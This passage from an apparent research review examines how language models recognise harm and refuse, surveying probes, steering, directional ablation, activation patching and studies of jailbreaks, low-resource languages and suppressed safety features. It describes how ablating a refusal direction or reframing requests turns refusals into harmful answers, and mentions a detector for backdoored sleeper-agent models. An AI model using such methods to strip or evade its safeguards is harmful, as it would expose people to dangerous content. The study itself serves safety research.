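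Work on agents, which are models that act through software tools, shows more cleanly that a model can hold information its output does not use. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) studied guard models, which label other models' activity safe or unsafe. They built pairs of records with identical messages and an identical final action, but removed part of the description of the tool the agent used from one record, which made the action unsafe. The guards' verdicts rated the unsafe record as less safe no more often than chance, while a direction in their activations ranked the pair correctly in up to 94% of cases. When Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool the agent never used, the direction's ranking fell to near chance, so it was not simply reacting to missing text.

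They also found that the direction for unsafe tool use was nearly perpendicular to the one for openly harmful content. A model may therefore recognise one kind of harm and miss the other, and its performance on violent or hateful requests is weak evidence of whether an agent will notice that it lacks permission to make a payment.

Probes generalize poorly to unfamiliar text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that scored above 98% on held-out examples from the datasets used for training. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% on its own dataset but detected only 41.7% of the harmful requests in another. Classifiers that only counted words often exceeded 95% on the familiar datasets, so a high score there does not require understanding harm.

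Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless and kept the sentence structure, so that a request to make a weapon became one to make bread. A Llama probe with 99.5% accuracy on the originals labelled only 20.6% of the harmless versions correctly. When the researchers rephrased those harmless versions, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had largely learned the phrasing of the harmful requests in the dataset.

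This shows that the probe failed, but not that the model did. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, came closer to testing the model by comparing classifiers that read activations with classifiers that read only the text. They used 15 models and 2,248 requests with misleading wording: harmful ones in mild or persuasive language, and harmless ones that sounded alarming or were framed as jailbreaks. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues set every classifier to flag harmless requests at the same rate as the model refused them.

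A linear probe detected 31.5% of the harmful requests after the model had processed the whole request but before it began to reply. A classifier using a general-purpose numerical summary of the text detected 32.7%. These results suggest that the models' activations held little information about harm that a good reader could not get from the text. The one clear exception was persuasively framed requests, which the probe ranked better than the text classifier did in all 15 models, with 2,000 training examples of each kind.

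Activations just before the reply mostly indicated whether the model was about to refuse. A simple method that compares them with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests did better, catching 44%, but when two models disagreed about whether to refuse a request, its result tended to follow each model's own decision. Part of its advantage also came from crude scoring, which counted a reply as an answer if a search found no refusal phrases. In a sample of 135 such replies to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help.

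Claims that a model "knew" a request was harmful depend on where and how researchers read its activations. The claim is safe to make when the request is plainly worded, but many models may be about as uncertain about cleverly reworded requests as their behaviour suggests. A better method could still find a signal that existing methods missed.

### Languages with little safety data

Safety training relies mostly on a few widely used languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request of similar structure, into 17 other languages and tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training data exists. With plain translation, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the tier with the most data, which includes English, and over 70% in the two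 tiers with the least.

Probes suggested that models comply with harmful requests for different reasons in different languages. In the upper three tiers, which include Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.85, even in languages where the models usually complied with harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, separation fell towards chance in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that in languages with middling support, the signal of harm is too weak, or takes too different a form, to trigger refusal, while in the least-supported languages the signal itself deteriorates.

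The conclusion about Yoruba and Zulu is firmer than the one about the middling languages. For the middling languages, the probes read activations just before the reply, where Mishra and colleagues found that the signal mostly tracks the decision to refuse, so a high score could partly reflect a weak tendency to refuse. Still, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) supports the idea that refusal can be weaker than recognition. In a multilingual model, the directions for harm in English and several Indian languages were closely aligned in the middle layers (cosine similarity of about 0.90), but refusal, which forms in later layers, was uneven across the languages.

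Behaviour alone is especially hard to interpret here. *Minionese* counts any coherent reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the model misunderstood the question. A small model can just as easily look safe because its command of the language is poor. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi from models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while in 51.5% the model had declined because of the language or failed to produce anything usable.

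### A disguised request recognised too late

Lindsey and colleagues traced, almost word by word, how a model failed to recognize a harmful request. They built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of units called features, many of which stand for a concept a person can name, and followed how features affected each other and the output. They then checked their account by changing features in the real model.

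The request was for help making a weapon, but the weapon's name was hidden in a word puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, wrote the name and began to give dangerous information, then refused at the start of the next sentence. The tracing suggests that the model did not know what the weapon was even as it wrote the name, because it worked out the pieces of the word separately and they were combined only in its output. Nothing inside the model represented the weapon until it could read the name it had written.

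Even then, the model only partly recognized the request. Features for the weapon became active, but features for *making* the weapon became active only after the model had restated the request in its own words. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened one of these missing features where the weapon's name first appeared, general features for harmful requests became active, and the model could be made to refuse immediately. Features that respond to the weapon's name in more general contexts never made refusal the most likely outcome, however strongly the researchers activated them. The model had lacked recognition of the act the user wanted, and supplying it restored refusal, as the recognition explanation predicts.

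A few words later, the same reply was failing for a different reason. Once the model had restated the request, it recognized the harm, and the relevant features reached about 80% of their strength in an ordinary refusal. Yet the chance that it would refuse at that point was only around 5%, because until the sentence ended, the pressure to finish it grammatically outweighed the pressure to refuse.

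This result comes from a single prompt on one model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a reason for caution about refusals too. When the weapon's name appeared with unusual spacing, the model refused even a harmless question about detecting it and wrongly implied that the user wanted to build one. The researchers suspect that the spacing resembled jailbreaks from the model's training, but they found no direct evidence.

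### Which failures the recognition explanation covers

Failure to recognize harm best explains harmful answers when the signal of harm is missing as the model commits to an answer. This happens with requests in the least-supported languages, requests whose meaning emerges only as the model writes, and framings that lead the model to call a dangerous request harmless. It probably also happens with many of the reworded requests in Mishra and colleagues' tests. It may happen when models translate hateful text too, but confirming that would require reading the activations during those runs.

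A failure to recognize harm does not explain why reasoning models comply with plain harmful requests, since they can generally tell such requests from harmless ones. It also does not explain cases in which a later part of the network determines the outcome after the harm has registered. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that save computation by skipping layers, gives two examples in which a probe at layer 16 strongly identified the request as harmful, but whether the model refused still depended on a single decision about a later layer. More examples of harmful requests would not obviously help such a model, because it had already identified the request correctly.

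## What an activation pattern is and how its causal role is tested

Most of the evidence so far comes from reading models' answers or activations. Reading alone cannot show that a pattern of activations causes harmful answers. To test for causation, researchers have to change the pattern while the model runs and see whether the answer changes.

An activation pattern is a regularity in a model's activations that recurs across many prompts. Researchers look for these patterns at three levels of detail: directions, sets of neurons or features, and circuits.

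### Directions, features and circuits

A direction is a vector $r$ in the space of activations, usually scaled to length 1. The dot product $r \cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions. If so, a larger dot product means that the concept is more strongly present, and adding the direction to the activation makes the model behave as if the concept were more strongly present. Barez and colleagues regard this hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others. They also warn that even if a direction turns refusal on and off, the model may represent refusal in other ways too.

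A neuron, in this context, is a single number inside an MLP block. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. One proposed reason is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so that concepts have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, tries to separate them again. It approximates each activation as

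$$h \approx \sum_i z_i f_i,$$

where the $f_i$ are a large fixed set of directions, called features, and nearly all of the strengths $z_i$ are zero for any one activation. A transcoder uses features in a similar way to imitate what an MLP block does to its input. Both are approximations, and many of the features they find may play no causal role in the model.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections that carry information between them. For example, when a small transformer reads "A B C A B", two attention heads together predict "C". The first copies information about each token to the next position, and the second uses this to find the token that followed the earlier "B". According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for.

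The activation explanation is a claim about a circuit, because it concerns the connection between harm recognition in one part of the network and the computation that begins a refusal. Much of the evidence for it comes from directions, which are easier to measure than circuits.

### Why blame requires an intervention

Suppose a direction is only weakly active whenever a model gives a harmful answer. The weak activation might cause the answer, or the disguise in the prompt might cause both separately. If the researchers measured the direction after the reply had begun, the weak activation might also result from the model's compliant opening words. The correlation would look the same in all three cases.

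*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, treats interpretability as causal mediation analysis. The prompt is the cause, the output is the effect, and an internal component is a mediator if the prompt affects the output partly through it. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

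To call a pattern the origin of a failure, researchers also need to show that it changed on the runs that failed. For example, a model could not refuse anything without its first layer, but that does not mean that jailbreaks act on that layer.

### Linear probes

The vector $w$ that a linear probe learns from labelled examples is one kind of direction. High accuracy on new examples shows that a simple classifier can extract information about the label from the activations. It does not show that any later part of the network uses this information, which may be left over from earlier processing. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers, cites work on agents in which a probe separated the cases almost perfectly (99% area under the curve) while the model failed to act on the information.

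A probe can also score well by memorising labels. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is called selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points, so its high score is weak evidence about the model. A low score is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form too complex for a linear probe to detect.

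Causal evidence matters little if the aim is only to detect dangerous behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to switch to dangerous behaviour when a trigger appears. Its creators built a direction from the model's activations on a generic question about whether it was doing something dangerous, paired with the answers yes and no. The detector identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Its creators suggested that the triggered and untriggered activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector's success therefore gives little reason to think that the model relies on this particular direction.

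### Difference in means

The simplest way to find a direction needs no trained classifier. Researchers average the activations for harmful requests, average those for harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x).$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 requests of each kind and computed the difference at every layer and at each token position between the end of the request and the start of the reply. They then tested these differences on 32 more requests of each kind and kept the one that best controlled refusal with little other effect.

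A difference in means alone shows only a correlation. It reflects every average difference between the two sets of requests, including topic, tone and length, unless the researchers match the sets carefully.

The direction that best detects a concept also may not be the one that best changes it. Suppose two classes of text differ by $(1, 1)$ on average, and the texts within each class have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The Fisher discriminant, the standard formula for the best linear detector, divides each difference by the variance and gives $(0.25, 1)$. The first axis gets a quarter of the second's weight because it is noisier. But turning a typical text of one class into a typical text of the other requires moving equally along both axes.

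Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes for truthfulness and sentiment, using three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in means than those that worked best for probing. So if steering along a probe's direction has no effect, that direction may be the wrong one to steer along, and the model may still use the concept.

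### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + a\,r.$$

The number $a$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. If adding a direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, then more activation along that direction is sufficient to produce refusal, at least in that setting. This does not show that the model's ordinary refusals arise the same way, because the added vector may affect several concepts at once or work through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

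The same value of $a$ can be a small change in one model and a very large one in another. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance of activations per dimension within a class of texts was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore measures the length of the added vector as a fraction of the residual stream's typical size at that layer.

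Steering too strongly damages the model's output in general. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the model's preference for the target concept and its ability to write coherent text that fits the task as they increased the steering strength. Preference rose roughly in a straight line at low strengths, then levelled off. Coherence was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. They suggest that coherence falls because activations normally occupy a limited region, and the later layers cannot process them reliably outside it. A heavily steered model that stops refusing may therefore be producing incoherent text, which a search for refusal phrases would not detect.

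To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker set the strength of each one so that all of them changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount. This keeps a direction from looking effective merely because it disrupts the model more, although equal disruption on neutral text does not guarantee equal disruption on harmful requests.

Another control is to compare the chosen direction with random ones of the same size, because steering along random or unrelated directions can also weaken refusal, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel*. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), which did not study refusal, used such a control. Suppressing several features together made a model write placeholder text. To test whether any change of that size would do the same, the researchers tried 50 random directions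 that changed the length and angle of the activations by nearly the same amount. These produced placeholder text far less often, so the effect depended on the direction of the change and not just on its size.

### Directional ablation

Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along a direction $r$ of length 1:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r.$$

Take an activation with two dimensions, $h = (5, 5)$, and the direction $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose length is 1 because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. The dot product is $5 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.8 = 7$, so the part to remove is $7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)$. What remains is

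$$h' = (5, 5) - (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

Its dot product with $r$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so it has no component along $r$. Arditi and colleagues applied the operation at every layer and token position because a later block could otherwise write the same component back into the residual stream.

If a behaviour disappears after the ablation, this suggests that the direction was necessary for it. Researchers can measure the effect as the share of the behaviour that the ablation removes. If a model refuses 90 out of 100 harmful requests before the ablation and 18 after it, the share is $1 - 18/90 = 0.8$. As with steering, researchers need to compare this figure with a baseline from removing random directions or components of the same size.

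Ablation can make a direction seem more important than it is, because it can remove other things too. In the example, both coordinates changed and the activation's length fell from about 7.1 to 1. If another concept partly shared the direction, the ablation would have damaged that concept as well. Zero may also be an abnormal dot product. If activations on ordinary text usually have a dot product of 3 with $r$, setting it to 3 would be a fairer test than setting it to 0.

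Ablation can also understate a direction's importance. A network often holds the same information in several places, and other components sometimes take over when one is removed. Barez and colleagues therefore caution that a model may have been using a direction even if ablating it leaves behaviour unchanged.

### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids having to choose an artificial value, because it copies activations from a real run of the model. Researchers run the model on two prompts, save the activations of some component $S$ from one run, and insert them into the other. Everything after that point proceeds as usual. The effect is

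$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$, $\tilde h_S$ is the inserted activation, and $M$ is some measure of the behaviour, such as the model's tendency to begin with a refusal.

Suppose a model refuses a plain harmful request but answers a disguised version. Copying a component's activation from the refused run into the answered one tests whether that component is sufficient to restore refusal. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain refusal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can trigger refusal alone, restoring one brings refusal back, but disrupting one changes nothing. If refusal needs both, disrupting one abolishes it, but restoring one is not enough. In either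 case, a researcher who ran only one test could draw the wrong conclusion.

How important a component appears also depends on whether its effect is measured in probabilities or in logits, the scores a model gives to tokens, because probability does not change linearly with the logit. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only possible tokens, and patching one component lowers the logit of "Sorry" relative to "Sure" from 4 to 2, the probability of "Sorry" falls from 0.98 to 0.88. If patching a second component then lowers the relative logit from 2 to 0, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.50. The second component looks nearly four times as important as the first when measured by probability, but equally important when measured by the difference in logits.

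### The indirect effect

Instead of following one token, researchers can measure how far a patch moves the whole distribution of possible next tokens. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, did this with pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differ by as few words as possible. They ran the model on both prompts, ran it again on the harmful prompt with one component's activations copied from the harmless run, and then calculated the indirect effect of that component $M$:

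$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = |P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}}| - |P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{harmless}}|.$$

Here $|P - Q|$ is the absolute difference between each token's probabilities under $P$ and $Q$, summed over the vocabulary. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no token in common.

Consider a vocabulary with only two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry":

| Run | Probability of "Sure" | Probability of "Sorry" |
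|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmful prompt | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Harmful prompt, patched | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Before the patch, the distance from the harmless run is $|0.2 - 0.9| + |0.8 - 0.1| = 1.4$. After the patch, it is $|0.6 - 0.9| + |0.4 - 0.1| = 0.6$. The indirect effect is $1.4 - 0.6 = 0.8$, so the patch closed more than half of the gap. If the patch had moved the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the distance would have grown to 1.6 and the indirect effect would have been $-0.2$.

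Ganguli and Moraffah interpret a positive value as a sign that the component contributes to harmful behaviour. In the example, however, the model was refusing the harmful prompt and the patch made it more likely to comply, so the component had been helping to produce the refusal. A positive value means only that the component carries some of the difference between the two prompts. Whether that difference favours refusal or compliance depends on which tokens gained probability, which the formula does not record. The formula also covers only the next token, whereas a harmful answer can be hundreds of tokens long.

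### Right answers by unnatural routes

An intervention that produces the expected result may do so by a route that the model never uses on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain why with a geometric example. Suppose that a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, and that a researcher combines the first coordinate of the point $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$. Both points lie on the edge of the disc, but the result, $(1, 1)$, lies outside it, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods move activations away from their normal distribution. This shift is harmless if it does not affect the later layers, but misleading if it activates a normally inactive pathway that happens to give the predicted answer.

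In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions succeeded for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the normal test prompts. The researchers switched them off after each intervention to see whether the intervention's success had depended on them.

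Rejecting interventions that push activations far from normal did not work as a safeguard against false successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", standard distance measures identified false successes less well than chance, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46. Liu and Chen got better results by holding later neurons within the range they show in natural runs with the same answer, and measuring how much of the effect vanished. This identified false successes with an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

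The danger was greatest for interventions that researchers had optimised to succeed. When Liu and Chen trained a search to find the most effective direction on the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through planted pathways that drove neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside that range, but the figure was about 30% for one restricted search on a grammar task in an unmodified Qwen model. These experiments did not involve refusal, so they do not show how often safety research has been misled. They do give a reason to trust a simple difference in means more than a direction trained to produce the desired result.

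### Features that others hold inactive

The absence of an activation is also ambiguous. On any given prompt, about 99% of the features in a sparse autoencoder or transcoder are inactive, and most methods ignore them. Swain and Dutta point out in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (October 2026) that a feature can be inactive for two reasons. Either the prompt contains nothing that would activate it, or the prompt drives it but other active features push it back below its threshold. A feature suppressed this way may matter a great deal to the answer, yet it looks the same as one that has no role.

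To tell the two apart, Swain and Dutta measured the drive towards a feature $f$ and the suppression acting on it separately:

$$\alpha_f = e_f \cdot \bar h, \qquad \gamma_f = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}|\, \bar a_s.$$

The vector $e_f$ is the direction that activates feature $f$, and $\bar h$ is the residual stream averaged over the prompt. The sum covers the active features $s$ that inhibit $f$, each with average activation $\bar a_s$ and a negative connection of strength $|w_{s \to f}|$. If a feature has a strong drive and strong suppression but little activation, the rest of the network may be keeping its activation low.

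Swain and Dutta tested this on five models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they selected 50 features that were much more active on refused requests than on harmless ones, then set them to zero one at a time. Depending on the model, zeroing the feature turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer for 78% to 100% of the features. A single changed refusal is a weak criterion, but zeroing the most influential feature changed 82.5% of the refusals tested.

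They then had another language model reframe refused requests, for example as fiction or technical documentation, until the target model complied. In Qwen3-8B, the activation of one safety feature fell from 44.1 to 19.9, while the suppression acting on it rose to 3.3 times its earlier level. This was a correlation, so they intervened on the suppression directly by multiplying the activations of the suppressing features by eight on requests that the models refused, without changing the wording. The safety features' activation fell by 42% on average, and 29% of the refusals turned into compliance. Doing the same to random active features in the same layers lowered the safety features' activation by 6% and turned 5% of the refusals into compliance.

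So suppression can cause compliance, though an eightfold increase is larger than the two- to fourfold increases that the jailbreaks typically produced in the most affected features. In the reverse experiment, weakening the suppressing features on a jailbroken prompt, or restoring the safety feature to its earlier level, rarely brought refusal back. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features together.

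Knowing that a feature is necessary for refusal is not enough to identify why refusal fails. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, removing one feature flipped 82.5% of refusals, but the jailbreaks succeeded without disabling that feature, which became 16% more active under them.

Suppressed features also make it harder to choose between the recognition and activation explanations. If a feature for some kind of harm is inactive during a harmful answer, the model may never have detected the harm. Or it may have had everything it needed to detect the harm, but features for storytelling or technical writing suppressed the harm feature.

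### Why knowledge and activations are not rival causes

Every harmful answer that draws on stored facts involves both the model's knowledge and its activations. The network computes its activations from its weights, and a stored fact affects an answer only when activations retrieve it.

The methods themselves blur the line. Xu and colleagues start from the fact that many steps in a transformer have the form $Wh + b$, where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ (the bias) are both weights. Steering the output of such a step gives

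$$Wh + b + a\,r = Wh + (b + a\,r),$$

which is the same as changing the bias. In the other direction, changing the matrix by $\Delta W$ alters the resulting activation by $\Delta W h$. The two are not identical in practice, since steering adds the same vector for every prompt while $\Delta W h$ depends on the prompt. Arditi and colleagues show a similar equivalence for directional ablation. Removing a direction from the residual stream at every layer gives exactly the same model outputs as editing the weights so that no component ever writes along that direction. The same operation therefore counts as a change to the activations or to the weights, depending on how someone chooses to carry it out.

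Whether the activations or the weights seem to be the cause depends on which answers are compared. Comparing one model's answers to two prompts, as with o3 and the pyrotechnic figures, points to the activations, while comparing two models' answers to the same prompt, as with the separate pretraining runs, points to the weights. Neither comparison shows whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway.

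A better, more specific question is which change would have stopped a particular model from answering a particular kind of harmful request while leaving the rest of its behaviour intact. The change could be removing the facts that the answer uses, adding a missing signal of harm, or restoring the influence of a signal that was already there.

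## Refusal and the recognition of harm as separate internal signals

According to the activation explanation, a model can detect harm without refusing, so the two signals must be at least partly separate inside the network. The first influential account of refusal did not separate them. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and reported that a single direction in each was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Ablating it made the models answer harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

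This refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests, which the models refused, with harmless ones, which they answered. Researchers have often assumed that the direction also measures how harmful a request seems to the model, but the comparison alone cannot establish this, because the two sets differed in both harmfulness and the models' response.

### Many directions with one effect

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request leaves out necessary details or calls for an ability the model lacks. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for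 refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete requests or missing abilities.

The directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect on whether the models refused. The researchers steered along each one on 200 prompts, divided equally between harmful and harmless requests that the model had originally refused or answered. Whichever direction they added, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the model refused almost everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing context.

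The directions differed more clearly under ablation. Removing the safety-refusal direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the four categories unrelated to safety or policy. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a style or subject.

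### Separating the signals by subtraction

A small invented example shows how a single direction can mix two signals. Suppose a model's activations had only two coordinates, the strength of its refusal signal and the strength of its harm signal:

| Request | Refusal | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 4 | 5 |
| Harmful, answered | 0 | 5 |
| Harmless, answered | 0 | 1 |

The usual comparison subtracts the harmless request from the refused harmful one:

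$$(4, 5) - (0, 1) = (4, 4).$$

This direction contains as much harm as refusal. The harmful request that the model answered makes it possible to separate them:

$$(4, 5) - (0, 5) = (4, 0), \qquad (0, 5) - (0, 1) = (0, 4).$$

The first result contains only refusal, because both requests are harmful. The second contains only harm, because the model answered both.

Ablating the mixed direction would be a misleading experiment. It removes the part of each activation that lies along that direction, which is $(4.5, 4.5)$ for $(4, 5)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for $(0, 1)$. Both activations become $(-0.5, 0.5)$, so the harmful and harmless requests are now identical to the model. If the model then answers the harmful one, nobody can tell whether it lost the refusal signal or the harm signal.

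A third coordinate, for missing information, reproduces much of what Joad and colleagues found. Let the direction for safety refusals be $(4, 4, 0)$ and the direction for incomplete requests be $(4, 0, 4)$. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{4 \times 4}{\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{32}} = 0.5,$$

yet adding either one raises refusal by the same amount. Removing the safety direction from $(4, 0, 4)$ leaves $(2, -2, 4)$, so an incomplete request keeps half of its refusal signal. Real activations have thousands of coordinates and need not divide this neatly, but the example shows that different reasons for refusing can feed one shared signal.

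### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

To separate the signals in real models, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt. A chat model's template adds a few fixed markers between these two positions to show where the user's turn ends. At both positions, the model has processed the entire request.

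The researchers averaged the model's activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, both at the end of the request and at the end of the prompt. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests the model answered and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the request, these activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused, so an answered harmful request was closer to the answered harmless ones.

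Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. Their slides report that its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests made models refuse them, so refusals alone were not enough to tell what each direction represented.

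The researchers therefore designed a test in which refusing a request and judging it harmful require opposite answers. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". On a request about making a bomb, subtracting it changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". A direction that merely promoted refusal would have made "No" more likely in the first case, so this is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of the request.

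The test is less informative about the refusal direction. Adding that direction left the answer to harmless requests at "No", which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the model's judgement had not changed. But adding it to the bomb request also produced "No", where the correct answer was "Certainly". The direction seems to promote negative or refusing words whatever the question, so the "No" on harmless requests may be due to this effect rather than to an unchanged judgement.

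With jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell overall, but the harm signal stayed strong for some kinds of attack. A classifier built on the harm signal correctly labelled 75% of persuasive jailbreaks of the Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. Mishra and colleagues' probe also had an advantage on persuasively framed requests.

Zhao and colleagues also examined models that had learned through further training to accept harmful requests. This training barely changed the harm signal, so a model can lose its tendency to refuse while keeping most of its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

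### How the signals differ between layers

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* studied a multilingual model in which refusal forms later than recognition of harm. The change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity between −0.10 and 0.10. The length of this change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, whereas the harm signal was weak.

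Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, compared the directions layer by layer in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To keep refusal out of the harm direction, they switched off the attention heads that refusal depended on most, then trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests. If $h^{\text{on}}$ and $h^{\text{off}}$ are average activations with those heads on and off, the harm direction is roughly

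$$v_H \propto h^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmful}} - h^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

For the refusal direction, they measured what the heads add on harmful requests and subtracted what they add on harmless ones:

$$v_R \propto \big(h^{\text{on}}_{\text{harmful}} - h^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \big(h^{\text{on}}_{\text{harmless}} - h^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmless}}\big).$$

The second subtraction removes side effects of switching off the heads that have nothing to do with refusal.

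The two directions pointed almost opposite ways in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9, but in deep layers their similarity approached that of random directions. Wu and colleagues interpret the early opposition as a reflex in which recognising harm holds back generation, and they think jailbreaks exploit the later separation.

The early opposition may come partly from the arithmetic. Rearranging the second formula gives

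$$v_R \propto \big(h^{\text{on}}_{\text{harmful}} - h^{\text{on}}_{\text{harmless}}\big) - \big(h^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmful}} - h^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmless}}\big),$$

and the last bracket is the harm direction itself, with a minus sign. Wherever the first bracket is small, or points the same way as the last one but is shorter, the refusal direction will oppose the harm direction whatever the network is doing.

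In deep layers, the harm and refusal directions are about as similar as two random directions, which in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional space usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. This geometry shows that harm and refusal can vary independently. But perpendicular directions can still be causally connected, because a later block can read one and write along the other, so testing whether one affects the other requires an intervention.

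Wu and colleagues ran two such interventions. In one, they added the harm direction while models answered 100 prompts that could be read as innocent or sinister, half asking for stories and half for instructions. In the other, they added the refusal direction to harmless requests from two datasets. The models had not refused any of these requests before.

| Model | Sinister readings before adding the harm direction | Sinister readings after | Share of the latter that led to refusal | Harmless requests refused after adding the refusal direction |
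|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 42% | 9.5% | 96% and 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 74% | 93.2% | 42% and 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 96% | 93.8% | 18% and 28% |

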